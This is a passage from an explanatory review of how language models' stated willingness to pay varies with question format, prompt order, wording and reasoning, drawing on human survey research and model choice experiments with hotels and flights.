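Surveys of people have the same problem, which researchers can sometimes measure by making respondents pay. In *A de-biased direct question approach to measuring consumers' willingness to pay*, Hofstetter, Miller and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned each of 826 students at a Swiss university to one of three kinds of question about a new gym bag.

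One group named the most they would pay, with no obligation to buy. A second group answered yes or no to a single price between 1.25 and 26.25 Swiss francs (a franc was worth about a dollar). The third group also named a maximum, but under a procedure called BDM, after Becker, DeGroot and Marschak. A computer drew a random price for each student, who had to buy the bag at that price if it was at or below their stated maximum. Otherwise, there was no sale.

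Under BDM, a student does best by answering honestly, because the stated maximum affects only whether the student buys, while the draw sets the price. Suppose the bag is worth 13 francs to a student. If the student states 18 and the draw is 15, they overpay by 2 francs. If they state 8 and the draw is 10, they miss a purchase that would have left them 3 francs better off. Stating 13 avoids both mistakes. In the study, 55 of the 277 students in this group had to buy the bag, and only one refused.

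The average under BDM was 13.04 francs. Students who named a maximum without having to pay gave significantly higher figures. The yes/no group's average didn't differ significantly from the BDM average, but too few students said yes at low prices and too many at high prices. Hofstetter and colleagues suggest that people treat the stated price as a hint about the bag's quality. These errors flatten the demand curve but largely cancel in the average, so a WTP derived from choices can be about right even when the answers at particular prices are misleading.

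Other studies disagree about which format gives more accurate or higher values. In *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, Schmidt and Bijmolt (2019) pooled 77 studies from 47 papers to compare direct questions with indirect methods such as conjoint analysis. Indirect methods overestimated what people really pay by 10 percentage points more than direct questions did, according to *Quick but not dirty*, a notice from Schmidt's institute, IfM. This contradicts the common view among marketing researchers that choices are more accurate. That view was one of Brand and colleagues' reasons for expecting conjoint to work well with a language model.

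*Which response format reveals the truth about donations to a public good?* notes that several earlier studies of public goods found lower values with open questions than with yes/no questions. Haiku's dollar figures are likewise lower than the values its votes imply. But when Andor, Frondel and Horvath surveyed about 6,000 German households for *Consequentiality, Elicitation Formats, and the Willingness-To-Pay for Green Electricity*, the open question tended to give higher values. Developers therefore have no standard correction from human surveys to apply to a model's answers.

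Real payment seems to reduce the disagreement. The donation study used real and hypothetical payments in both formats, and the format mattered far more when the payments were hypothetical. Hypothetical answers can also be far too high. *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods*, a review of 159 comparisons, found that stated WTP averaged 3.2 times actual WTP.

### Why a model can't be made to pay

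A question is incentive compatible if answering truthfully is in the respondent's own interest. BDM is incentive compatible, and a yes/no referendum that decides a real policy can be too. One household's vote matters only if it tips the result, and then the household does best by voting yes if the policy is worth more to it than the tax and no if it is worth less.

Both arguments depend on a respondent who gains or loses something. A model that advises on a gym bag doesn't get the bag or pay for it, so only the user loses money if the model overstates its value. A developer could train a model with points awarded under the BDM rule, but the points would have to reflect what the bag is worth to the user, so someone would already need to know the value that the question is meant to measure. Nobody needs to know it in advance when the respondent is a person, because the person receives the actual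 bag.

Telling a model that it will be paid isn't a substitute for a real incentive. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) scores how well a model's choices fit a single set of preferences, with 1 as a perfect score. Removing the payment scheme from the prompt lowered GPT's score on risky choices by only 0.004. Hypothetical stakes had a larger effect on Qwen, whose score on risky choices fell from 0.932 when the stakes were multiplied by ten to 0.802 when they were multiplied by a thousand. These scores measure consistency, so they can't show whether the choices became more or less truthful.

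*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) raises a more basic objection, which concerns the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction. In this auction, each bidder pays for the loss their presence causes the others, so bidding one's true value is always best. The paper argues that this guarantee fails for language models because a model's valuation changes with its prompt, so it has no single true value to report. The formal claim, that a model can gain by bidding as if it had a different prompt, is doubtful. Once the prompt is fixed, the model has one valuation, and the usual proof that honest bidding is best applies. But the proof doesn't show which prompt gives the valuation that matches the user's.

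Alexander and Kling propose two related tests that do make sense for a model, though their own study includes neither. Instead of testing for incentive compatibility, a researcher can check whether the setup encourages the model to tell users what they want to hear. The substitute for real payment is to check whether the value a model states matches its actions, for example by comparing its stated maximum for a flight with the fares at which it books.

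## Wording, order and reasoning within one type of question

Prompts that use the same type of question can still differ in how they describe each item, which option they put first, what they include about the user, and whether they let the model reason in writing or require an immediate answer. Researchers have varied these details mostly in choice queries about hotels and flights.

A model's stated value can reasonably change when the prompt adds information about the item or the user. If the prompt adds that a hotel's club serves breakfast, the club becomes more attractive, and if it adds that the user is a student on a tight budget, most dollar values should fall. Swapping the order of two rooms or replacing a comma with a semicolon adds no such information, so the value should stay the same. Some changes are harder to classify. "Only $200" is the same fare as "$200", but a reader could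 take "only" as a hint that the fare is low for the route.

### Three models choose hotel rooms

Reusens and colleagues took their rooms from a 2015 study in which Masiero and colleagues examined what guests would pay at a hotel in Hong Kong. The rooms differ in six features and in price, which ranges from HK$1,600 to HK$3,200 a night (one US dollar is about HK$7.80). There are 480 possible combinations, which Reusens and colleagues paired at random to make 240 choices. They asked each model to pick room A or B for a user it knew nothing about. They set the temperature, which controls randomness in the output, to zero. They then swapped the two rooms in every pair and asked again.

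The table shows the values in Hong Kong dollars that a logit model derives from these choices. The first figure in each cell comes from the original order and the second from the swapped order.

| Feature | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Hotel guests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 511 / 193 | 116 / 365 | 264 / 241 | 771 |
| One floor higher | 8 / 28 | 11 / 4 | 11 / 11 | 22 |
| Club access | 1,874 / 1,529 | 1,349 / 1,473 | 849 / 725 | 437 |
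| Wine and beer in the mini bar | 325 / 517 | 304 / 211 | 165 / 157 | 226 |
| Guest smartphone | 1,287 / 1,259 | 377 / 378 | 128 / 190 | 164 |
| Free cancellation | 1,616 / 1,234 | 712 / 747 | 439 / 403 | 122 |

The swap gives the models no information, yet it triples GPT-4o's value for the view and cuts Llama's by more than half. Part of this change is imprecision, because GPT-4o's weight on the view in the first run was too small to distinguish from zero, and 240 choices are too few to estimate seven weights very precisely. Gemini's values changed much less.

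The logit model also has a constant for a general tendency to pick A or B. Dividing it by the price weight gives its value in money, as with any other feature. Reusens and colleagues don't report this figure, but their weights imply that being listed first was worth about HK$960 to Llama in one run and HK$660 in the other. That is more than Llama would pay for the harbour view. For Gemini, being listed first was worth HK$100 to HK$150. GPT-4o slightly preferred the second room. The first room was always labelled A, so the preference could be for the letter instead of the position.

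### Longer descriptions

The prompt describes club access at the greatest length, explaining that it includes breakfast and evening cocktails in a panoramic restaurant. When the researchers cut this explanation, Llama's value for the club fell from HK$1,874 to HK$864. Averaged over both orders, the value fell by almost half for all three models.

They also lengthened the description of the harbour view to mention beautiful boats that belong to very famous people and the most beautiful sunsets over the water. Gemini's value for the view nearly doubled, and Llama's and GPT-4o's more than quadrupled. Based on the averages in the table, Llama's value rose above HK$1,400 and GPT-4o's above HK$960. Both values had been far below what guests would pay, and the longer description raised them well above it.

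Reusens and colleagues treat both results as a weakness that hotels could exploit. The view result supports this better than the club result, because a traveller who learns that club access includes breakfast has a good reason to pay more for it. The text about the view also contains some information, that the view reaches far and includes the sunset, but most of it is praise. The researchers didn't test a version that gives the same facts in plain words, which they would need to separate the effect of praise from the effect of facts.

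Three paraphrases of the room descriptions come closer to a pure change of wording. Across them, Gemini's values stayed fairly stable, GPT-4o's varied more, and Llama's varied most, with some of its values turning negative. Quoting prices in US dollars changed most values little. The main exceptions were a higher value for the club from GPT-4o and, in one run, a negative value for higher floors from Llama. The researchers also ran the choices ten times at a temperature of 0.7. The values scattered around those from temperature zero, again most widely for Llama and least for Gemini.

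### When no sensible value comes out

Information about the user should change the values, and it did, sometimes by implausibly large amounts. Showing the models three past choices in which the user took the more expensive room raised the value of club access by a factor of 6.4 for Llama, 8.5 for GPT-4o and 10 for Gemini. An increase makes sense here, but the values sometimes moved in the wrong direction. One clear example of the user choosing the cheaper room raised GPT-4o's values for every feature except the mini bar.

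In another test, the prompt described a business traveller whose company pays for everything and who wants a comfortable stay. Gemini's value for club access was HK$92,562 a night, or about US$12,000, although no room in the experiment cost more than HK$3,200. This is probably because its price weight was close to zero. Willingness to pay is also much less meaningful here, because the traveller doesn't pay. When the researchers added three expensive past choices to the prompt, Gemini favoured higher prices, and all its values were negative.

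The opposite problem arose with a student who wanted to travel as cheaply as possible. Price perfectly predicted Gemini's choices, so the researchers couldn't calculate any values, because a logit model has no best price weight when a larger one always fits slightly better. Llama and GPT-4o chose the cheapest room in more than 95% of cases, and several of their values were negative, including Llama's −HK$190 for club access.

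Reusens and colleagues consider Gemini's behaviour unrealistic because even a thrifty traveller might pay a little more for free cancellation. But when two rooms in this experiment differ in price, they differ by at least HK$400, so a student who would pay at most HK$300 for all the extras together would also take the cheaper room every time. The experiment would need smaller price differences to distinguish such a student from one who cares only about price.

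### How sharply a model chooses and what it favours

A prompt can change a model's choices by changing either the model's preferences or how consistently it follows them.

Suppose (with invented numbers) that a model's score for a hotel room rises by 1 for each extra point in the guest reviews and falls by 0.01 for each extra dollar. Its willingness to pay for a review point is then $100. Given a choice between two rooms, one of which is rated one point higher and is $50 more expensive, it picks the higher-rated room 62% of the time. If both weights triple, it picks that room 82% of the time. Its choices are more consistent, but its willingness to pay is still $100. If instead only the original weight on reviews doubles, willingness to pay rises to $200, because the model now gives quality more weight relative to price.

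Kireyev separates the two in PriceBench, published in September 2026. It uses 179 real hotels in New York, with prices from $45 to $1,650 a night. Kireyev gave each of the 28 models 3,600 tasks, half with two rooms and half with three, and presented every task in two orders. The prompt did not describe the user's preferences.

Before estimating any preferences, Kireyev checked whether the models responded to the rooms at all. Five chose whichever of two reference rooms came first at least 88% of the time:

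- Llama 3.2 1B (100%)
- Mistral 7B (99.5%)
- Qwen3 0.6B (98.5%)
- Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B (88.2% each)

All five are small open-weight models, but size doesn't fully explain the result, since Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma3 4B are smaller than some of them and passed. When the temperature was raised to 0.7, four of the five still kept picking the first room. The fifth, Qwen3 0.6B, spread its choices evenly, but they still hardly depended on the rooms' features. Testing both orders is essential because, in a single order, a model that always picks the first room could appear to prefer whatever the first rooms had in common.

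For the other 23 models, Kireyev's main estimates use the logarithm of the price, so an extra dollar matters less for an expensive room than for a cheap one. At $250 a night, the value of one review point (on a ten-point scale) is

WTP = $250 × (weight on review score)/(size of the weight on log price)

Multiplying both weights by the same number leaves this ratio unchanged, so it measures what a model favours regardless of how sharp its choices are. Among the 20 models with reliable estimates, the ratio runs from $68 for Gemma2 9B to $1,071 for Phi-4 Mini. These rates apply to small differences, so Phi-4 Mini's figure means that it would pay somewhat over $100 for a tenth of a point.

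The value of a review point had almost no relation to how sharply a model chose (a correlation of −0.09). Within one product family, it was $107 for GPT-5.4, $222 for GPT-5.4 Mini and $500 for GPT-5.4 Nano. On the two-room tasks, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini at $393. Kireyev's review of human studies found values between zero and about $61 per point, below every model's figure, though those studies measured somewhat different things.

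### The same hotels with four other prompts

Kireyev then gave six of the models four variants of the prompt. The first presented the rooms as JSON data and the second moved the price to the top of each description, but neither added information. The third told the model to book for a value-conscious client, and the fourth had it reason in writing before choosing. The table gives the value of a review point under each variant.

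| Model | Original | JSON | Price first | Value-conscious client | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2 9B | $70 | $43 | $98 | $215 | $37 |
| Qwen3 4B | $128 | $203 | $134 | $150 | $56 |
| Gemma3 27B | $209 | $228 | $241 | $632 | not run |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | $212 | $253 | $173 | $427 | $176 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | $462 | $619 | $465 | $748 | $281 |
| Phi-4 Mini | $1,020 | no estimate | $1,406 | $1,063 | $147 |

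Layout alone can change the value a model states. Gemma2 9B's value was $43 with JSON and $98 with the price first, a gap well beyond the margin of error. Phi-4 Mini has no estimate under JSON because its price weight was indistinguishable from zero.

The client description raised all six values. For Gemma2 9B, the weight on price fell by almost two thirds while the weight on reviews barely changed. Some increase could be right, since a client who wants value for money may care about quality. But a developer who wrote "value-conscious" to mean "thrifty" would raise the values when they meant to lower them.

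Written reasoning lowered the value for all five models tested with it. The drop was largest for Phi-4 Mini, from $1,020 to $147, because its weight on reviews fell by more than two thirds and its weight on price doubled. Reasoning adds no facts about the rooms or the user, so the two figures can't both be the user's willingness to pay. In the water-quality survey, by contrast, reasoning raised the dollar figures that two models gave in answer to an open question.

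Kireyev concludes that the format affects how sharply a model chooses but not what it prefers. That is true only in the sense that no model began to prefer worse reviews or clearly higher prices. The dollar values do not depend on how sharply a model chooses, yet they changed by a factor of three for Gemma2 9B with the client description and by a factor of seven for Phi-4 Mini with reasoning. Kireyev acknowledges in the appendix that these two variants changed what the models prefer.

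The ranking of the models changed less than the dollar amounts. The rank correlation with the original values was 1.00 for JSON, 0.94 with the price first, 0.89 with the client description and 0.70 with written reasoning. A random ordering of five models would reach at least 0.70 about 12% of the time, so that result is weak evidence of a stable ranking. Phi-4 Mini moved from the highest of the five values to the third highest.

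Lengthening the list of rooms reduced predictive accuracy less. Kireyev used weights fitted to choices between pairs of rooms to predict choices from new sets of five. For the five models tested, the predictions were right 42% to 52% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

### Testing single edits

These experiments change a whole description or layout at once, whereas *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* tests one edit at a time. Behnam Mohammadi first released the paper in March 2024 and has since rewritten it around newer models. The rewritten version cites work from September 2026. Its main example offers a five-hour flight for $200 and a two-hour flight for $350. Mohammadi used four open-weight models and read the probability of each answer directly, so none of the differences between answers come from random sampling.

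Adding four invisible characters after the question raised the chance of Meta's Muse Glimmer picking the cheaper flight from 44% to 53%. For Google's Gemma 4 12B, adding five blank lines lowered that chance from 92% to 59%. Repeating the same prompt can't reveal this sensitivity, because the probabilities change only when the text does. The 15 calls per question in the dollar audit can't reveal it either.

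The effect of one edit can also depend on which other edits have been made. With the original wording, raising the cheaper flight's price by $150 lowered Muse Glimmer's log-odds of choosing it (the logarithm of the ratio of the two choices' probabilities) by 3.25. After ten small edits to the wording, such as replacing "the following" with "these" and a comma with a semicolon, the same price increase lowered them by 2.50. The amount of the combined change attributed to the price therefore depends on whether the price or the wording changes first.

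Mohammadi settles this with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. It averages the effect of each change over every order in which the changes could be made. If the ten edits count as a single change, there are two orders, and the effect of the price increase is the average of −3.25 and −2.50, or about −2.88. Mohammadi also counted each edit separately, testing all 2,048 combinations of the ten edits and the price increase.

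For Muse Glimmer and Qwen 3.8 27B, the absolute Shapley values of the ten edits added up to more than that of the price change in half of the 16 flight questions. For the two Gemma models, the price change outweighed the edits in three quarters of the questions. Because this comparison sets ten edits against one price change, a typical single edit mattered much less than the price change. The models' choices also depended on the flights themselves. When one flight was better in one respect and no worse in the other, every model chose it with a probability above 90%.

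An average can also hide effects that cancel out. Putting both flights on one line raised Muse Glimmer's log-odds by 0.38 when it was the only edit and lowered them by 0.38 when it was the last of ten edits. The effect of adding "only" before the $200 fare also varied. Across 1,024 versions of the question, it made Muse Glimmer more likely to choose the cheaper flight in 347 and less likely in 429, and it made no difference in 248, so a researcher who tried one version could have reported either effect.

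### How far the edits move a dollar value

For each of the 1,024 wordings, the appendix fits a single value of an hour saved to the choices on all 16 flight questions. It then repeats the original wording with a description of the user added.

| Model | Original wording | Range over 1,024 wordings | "You are a consumer" | Budget-conscious consumer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | $55 | $50 to $65 | $53 | $31 |
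| Muse Glimmer | $61 | $47 to $86 | $57 | $46 |
| Gemma 4 31B | $51 | $44 to $57 | $59 | $25 |
| Gemma 4 12B | $51 | $45 to $60 | $52 | $25 |

Describing the user as budget-conscious lowered every model's value below the range for equivalent wordings, though only just for Muse Glimmer. For the other three models, this description moved the value further than any equivalent wording did, as it should. It lowered Muse Glimmer's value from $61 to $46, but one equivalent wording moved it further, to $86. "You are a consumer" adds almost no information, and it hardly changed Gemma 4 12B's value, even though it lowered that model's chance of picking the cheaper flight in the main example from 92% to 56%. So a value fitted to many questions can stay fairly steady even when choices on individual questions change a lot.

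The steadiness may be partly an artefact of the design. The flights differ in price by $150 or nothing, and in length by three hours or nothing. A model that counted "cheaper" and "faster" as equal advantages, without weighing the amounts, would appear to value an hour at $150/3, or $50, and the estimates are all close to that. The same calculation gives $15 a mile for the hotels in the study and $0.78 a gigabyte for the phones, and the estimates with the original wording are $12 to $17 and $0.68 to $0.98. Mohammadi notes that the formula doesn't force this match. Questions with other price gaps would show whether the models respond to the amounts.

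Even so, Muse Glimmer's highest value for an hour is 1.8 times its lowest, with no change in the facts. If dollar questions are equally sensitive to wording, that may explain some of the disagreement between item queries and offer-pair queries.

### Buying and selling prices

A question about one item can also ask for the lowest price the user would accept for it. Under quasi-linear utility, the answer should equal the most the user would pay, because an owner is also indifferent between keeping and selling the item when the price equals its value.

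People usually ask for more to give up something they own than they would pay to get it, which economists call the endowment effect. In the classic experiments, students who had received a coffee mug wanted roughly twice as much for it as other students would pay. Wealth effects can also make the selling price higher than the buying price. The tenant in the earlier invented example has $2,500 and would pay at most $900 for the first apartment. If they already had both the apartment and the $2,500, they would need $1,100 to give the apartment up.

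Small open models tested in 2026 showed the reverse, with buying prices above selling prices, which wealth effects of this kind can't explain. Saying that the user owns the item adds information, but it could push the price either way. People tend to own things they like, which should raise the selling price, but a model might treat an owned item as second-hand and state a lower one. If the item is the same in both questions, a program that buys at up to $12 and sells for as little as $10 can lose $2 each time it buys and resells the item.

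## Why the form of the question may change the number

Ford and colleagues show that different questions about the same offers produce different dollar values, but they don't identify the cause. Psychologists have studied a similar effect in people since the early 1970s, and most of the possible explanations come from that work.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Suppose a safer bet gives an 80% chance of winning $20 and a riskier one gives a 20% chance of winning $80, so both pay $16 on average. Someone asked which bet they would rather play may choose the safer one, but price it at $15 and the riskier one at $19 when valuing each separately. This invented example shows a preference reversal, which resembles a conflict between a choice query and two item queries.

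In *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions* (1971), Slovic and Lichtenstein reported the pattern in three experiments. They varied whether people bid to buy or to sell, and whether people played the bets for real or earned an hourly wage. They suggested that people set a price by starting from the amount to be won and adjusting it downwards, but have no such starting point when they choose between bets.

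The economists Grether and Plott were sceptical. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), they describe their experiments as "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". But Collins and James (2015) note that the reversals persisted despite their changes to the method. In *The preference reversal phenomenon*, Grether and Cox (1996) later tested the effects of incentives, repetition, feedback and markets, and made reversals less common.

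A reversal, in which a person chooses the safer bet but puts a higher price on the riskier one, could arise because their preferences are circular or because one of the prices is wrong. Offering a sure payment of $17, which lies between the two prices, helps to distinguish these cases. Someone who prices the riskier bet at $19 should prefer it to $17, so if they take the $17, they have overpriced that bet. They priced the safer bet below $17, so if they prefer it to $17, they have underpriced it. If neither happens, their preferences are circular, because they prefer the safer bet to the riskier one, the riskier one to $17, and $17 to the safer bet.

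In *The causes of preference reversal*, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990) concluded that the reversals happen mainly because the method of asking changes the answer, and in particular because people overprice bets with a small chance of a large prize. They also concluded that circular preferences don't adequately explain the reversals.

No published study seems to have compared a language model's prices for lotteries with its choices between them. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) tested early instruction-tuned models on lottery choices that reveal people's attraction to guaranteed prizes. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) uses 140,000 choices between products to compare models with theories of human choice. In both studies, the model chooses an option but doesn't state a price.

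### Extra weight on dollar features

Tversky and colleagues attribute the overpricing to scale compatibility, the tendency for a feature to count for more when it is in the same units as the answer. A price is in dollars, so the size of the prize matters more when people set a price than when they choose.

In a shopping query, the dollar feature is the listed price. An item query asks for a dollar answer but contains no dollar feature, while an offer-pair query contains two. Suppose that a model gives the price gap in an offer-pair query an extra weight c. Its answer is then

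r = U(y) − U(x) − (1 + c)(q − p)

and the residual against the item queries is −c(q − p). This always favours the cheaper offer and grows with the price gap. In the invented flight example, the gap is $80 and the residual is −$25, so c is about 0.31. The model would be treating each dollar of the price gap as $1.31.

This account fits some of the audit's results. Hotel prices in the audit often differ by $450 or more, and hotels have the largest residuals. The extra weight would also cancel along a path, because the steps' price gaps add up to the whole gap. Offer-pair answers should therefore agree with one another better than with answers to item queries, and they do. But the account can't explain why so many path sums still differ from the direct answers.

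The sign of the residuals would be a better test. If a model gives too much weight to price, the residuals should favour the cheaper offer, and if it treats a high price as evidence of quality, they should favour the more expensive one. Ford and colleagues report the size of the residuals but not their sign.

### Features that are hard to judge alone

A person may also ignore a feature because they can't tell whether its value is good or bad. In a 1996 experiment, the psychologist Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay for two music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered $24 for the new-looking one and $20 for the torn one. People who saw both offered $19 for the new-looking one and $27 for the torn one. Anyone can tell that a torn cover is a defect, but few people know whether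 10,000 entries is a lot until they see a dictionary with twice as many.

If this happens in models, item queries should understate differences in unfamiliar features, and offer-pair queries should reveal them. Path sums should mostly agree with direct answers, because every step shows two offers. The effect might be weaker than in people, since a model has probably read about enough dictionaries or apartments to know what is typical. But the other options shown do affect a model's preferences, as they did in Buchanan and Foster's investment menus.

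An item query that described both flights without prices, but asked for the most the user would pay for only one of them, could test this explanation. If the answers then matched the offer-pair answers, the missing comparison would be the likely cause of the difference. The dollar audit didn't include such a query.

### Listed prices as anchors

An anchor is a number that pulls an estimate towards itself, even if the number is irrelevant. In a 2003 experiment by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, students turned the last two digits of their social security number into a price, said whether they would pay that price for a product, and then stated the most they would pay. Students with higher digits stated higher amounts. Some later replications found much weaker effects.

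Offer-pair queries contain two possible anchors, while item queries contain none. If a model starts from B's listed price and adjusts it too little, its answer will be too close to zero. That would understate the preferred offer's advantage but wouldn't reverse the preference. The invented flights would need another explanation, because their offer-pair answer has the opposite sign.

Answers to item queries may be anchored too. A model may draw on a typical market price from its training data, as Brand and colleagues suspected when their model's stated willingness to pay for a laptop was close to the retail price.

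One test is to raise both listed fares by $20. The price gap stays the same, so under quasi-linear utility the answer should too. If it changes, the model may be anchoring on the prices, but it may also be treating them as signs of quality. Adding a booking reference to the prompt, such as 285 or 850, would help to distinguish these explanations, because the reference is unrelated to the flight's quality.

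Familiar prices could have a similar effect without appearing in the prompt. Suppose that two flights are worth $274 and $326 to the user. A model that rounds each valuation to the nearest $50 will answer $250 and $350, which makes the difference $100 instead of $52. If it rounds the smaller amounts in offer-pair answers to the nearest $5, it will state a difference of $50. Rounding alone could therefore put the results of the two forms $50 apart. Round amounts do seem to affect some models, as the sudden refusals in *Cash or Comfort?* suggest, but it is not known whether rounding contributes to the audit's residuals.

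### Hard comparisons and compressed prices

Some choices are easy because they require no real trade-off. Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, give the example of a phone plan that costs $10.95 a month plus $4.45 per gigabyte. A plan at $11 a month and $3.45 per gigabyte is clearly better for almost anyone. A plan at $32 a month and $1.60 per gigabyte is harder to judge, because the buyer has to weigh the higher monthly fee against cheaper data.

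In their model, a person has only a noisy impression of which option is better. The impression becomes more precise as this ratio rises:

|value of x − value of y| / distance between x and y

The distance measures how much the options' features differ, so for a given difference in value, similar options are easier to compare. Shubatt and Yang tested this idea on choices between products, lotteries and delayed payments. People were 15 percentage points more likely to change their answer to a repeated question when the trade-off was hardest than when it was easiest.

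The model predicts that difficulty affects choices and prices differently. When someone chooses between two options, noise causes mistakes but doesn't systematically favour either one. When they value an option against a range of prices, uncertainty moves their answer towards the middle of the range.

This could produce the reversal in the two invented bets. Suppose the safer bet is worth $15 to someone and the riskier one $12, so they choose the safer bet. To price the riskier bet, they consider amounts from $0 to $80, with a midpoint of $40. If they give three quarters of the weight to their own impression and one quarter to the midpoint, their price is 0.75 × 12 + 0.25 × 40, or $19. The safer bet is easier to compare with a sure payment, so its price stays close to $15. They therefore price the riskier bet higher, although their preferences haven't changed.

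Shubatt and Yang then had people value the bets in probabilities instead of dollars, by stating what chance of winning would make a bet as good as another option. The overall mismatch between valuations and choices disappeared. It also disappeared for delayed payments when people named a delay instead of an amount of money. These results don't rule out scale compatibility, which also implies that the unit of the answer matters.

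In the equivalent test for a shopping model, researchers would ask how long the faster flight could take before the user became indifferent between the two offers. Ford and colleagues asked only for dollar amounts.

Compression might also explain why path sums drift away from direct answers. The following calculation is an illustration that neither paper makes. Suppose that the true difference between two offers is d and that a model answers d − hd², where h is a small positive number. Large differences then shrink by a larger share than small ones. If a path divides the difference into k equal steps, its sum is d − hd²/k, and the gap between the path sum and the direct answer is

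hd²(1 − 1/k)

This gap grows quickly at first and then levels off. GPT-5.5's path error was 5.8% at two steps, so the formula predicts 8.7% at four steps, 10.2% at eight and 10.9% at 16. The measured errors were close, at 8.6%, 10.9% and 11.6%, but each figure averages only four paths, and the other five models' errors grew faster than the formula allows. If compression shrank every difference by the same share, the steps would still add up to the direct answer.

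### What averaging can and can't remove

Averaging repeated calls removes noise that is as likely to raise an answer as to lower it. It doesn't remove a bias that the noise causes. Suppose that a model's impression of an item's value on one call is v + ε, where v is the true value and ε is noise with a mean of zero. The model gives this impression a weight of w and gives the rest to a typical value m:

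answer = w(v + ε) + (1 − w)m

Over many calls, ε averages out and the mean approaches wv + (1 − w)m, which is $19 for the riskier bet. More calls would estimate the $19 more precisely but would not bring it closer to $12.

The weight w should be smaller when the impression is noisier, which moves the answer closer to the typical value. In the standard model with normal distributions, w equals the variance of values across items divided by the sum of that variance and the noise variance. If the noise variance is a third of the variance across items, w is 3/4.

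A lower limit on answers can have the same effect. Suppose an item is worth $5 to the user, and the model's impression of that value is $15 on half the calls and −$5 on the other half. A model asked for a maximum price will rarely give a negative number, so it will answer $0 instead of −$5. Its answers will then average $7.50, which is 50% too high.

Researchers can control one source of noise in a model that they can't control in a person. Buchanan and Foster show that when a model answers with a single token (a word or part of a word), the standard sampling rule is mathematically the same as the random-utility model that economists use for human choices. With two options, A and B, and no probability on any other answer, it gives

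P(A) = 1/(1 + exp(−(u_A − u_B)/τ))

Here u_A and u_B are the model's internal scores for the two answers, and τ is the temperature. If A's score is 0.5 higher, the model picks A 62% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88% of the time at 0.25. Lowering the temperature makes the choices more regular but doesn't change the scores, so any compression or bias in them remains. In the hotel experiment by Reusens and colleagues, swapping the rooms changed the values even at a temperature of zero, so random sampling can't have been the cause.

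### Different noise with the same preferences

Choices and prices can also appear to conflict when neither is biased. In *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) consider the case where people's preferences are stable but the two methods are noisy to different degrees. Under their basic assumptions, someone who prefers the safer bet should favour it more than half the time under both methods, but the two percentages may differ.

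Differences between people can widen the gap. Imagine that 60% of a group prefer the safer bet and 40% prefer the riskier one:

| Group | Favour the safer bet when choosing | Favour the safer bet when pricing |
|---|---|---|
| People who prefer the safer bet (60%) | 95% | 55% |
| People who prefer the riskier bet (40%) | 45% | 5% |
| Everyone | 75% | 35% |

Most choices are for the safer bet, but most prices are higher for the riskier one. Yet in each group, choices and prices each match the group's true preference more than half the time. These invented figures are extreme, but the basic assumptions allow them.

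O'Donoghue and colleagues applied this reasoning to 323 earlier experiments and to 424 more in which the same people both chose and gave valuations. In roughly 70% to 80% of the experiments, people favoured the safer option more often when choosing than when giving valuations, which is the usual evidence for preference reversals. But even under the strictest assumptions about noise, only 20% of the earlier experiments and 12% of the others differed significantly from what stable preferences allow.

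A more powerful test gave a different result. When the researchers linked each person's choices to their valuations and assumed bell-curve distributions, they rejected stable preferences in about 80% of 84 groups of data. Choices were more cautious than valuations in about half the groups and less cautious in the rest. A rejection could also mean that the distributions were not bell curves.

Unequal noise matters most when researchers compare percentages, such as how often a model picks an offer and how often its stated prices favour that offer. It can't explain the dollar audit by itself, because Ford and colleagues compare averages, and noise with a mean of zero averages out whatever its size. Noise produces a lasting gap in dollars only if it biases the answers, as it does in Shubatt and Yang's account.

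### A value measured badly or a value constructed by the question

O'Donoghue and colleagues describe a disagreement about what the human results mean. Many researchers who study preference reversals conclude that people construct a preference in response to each question rather than having stable ones. Others think that stable preferences exist and that prices, choices or both measure them badly. Some of them treat choices as the "gold standard" and prices as the faulty measure.

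The same dispute applies to models. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) takes the measurement view. It estimates a single set of preferences, along with parameters for random choice and occasional lapses, from choices in ten established economic tests and five new ones. If the tests change a model's preferences, the estimated set is a blend that may not describe the model's behaviour in any one test.

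Gu, Wang and Han (2025) are closer to the constructed view in *Alignment Revisited*. They asked models about general principles and then gave them specific scenarios with two options. The probability of following a principle changed by an average of 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, on a scale from 0 to 1. Gu and colleagues suggest that a model infers a guiding principle from each scenario, so a small change in the details can lead it to use a different one.

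Some of the comparisons, however, don't show a real conflict. One general question is whether people put looks before money when they choose a partner. In the matching scenario, the model takes the role of a man called Peter and has to say which of two women he likes. A model can consistently answer that most people care more about money and still choose the more attractive woman for Peter.

Vague preference descriptions are a reason to take the constructed view of dollar values seriously, because each question may lead the model to read "somewhat more" differently. But vague wording also makes offers harder to compare, which should increase noise and compression even if the model has a stable value. If a more precise description removed the disagreement, both accounts could explain the change.

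Putting the audit's questions to people wouldn't settle the dispute, because a human inconsistency has the same two readings.

A more informative experiment would start with models whose values the researchers know. Buchanan and Foster did something similar when they trained an open model to have preset levels of risk tolerance, and its choices matched the targets closely. Researchers could train copies of a model on choices between flights, so that one copy values an hour saved at $20, another at $40 and a third at $60. They would then ask each copy the item and offer-pair queries, which it hadn't seen in training.

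Suppose the item queries consistently return 75% of the trained value and the offer-pair queries 125%. The researchers could use these percentages to correct the original model's answers. If its item queries imply $45 an hour and its offer-pair queries $75, both become $60 after correction, which suggests one stable value that the two kinds of question distort differently. If the offer-pair queries imply only $50, the corrected values are $60 and $40. The known distortions then can't explain the disagreement, and the constructed view becomes more plausible. Training that changed a copy's choices but not its dollar answers would also support the constructed view.

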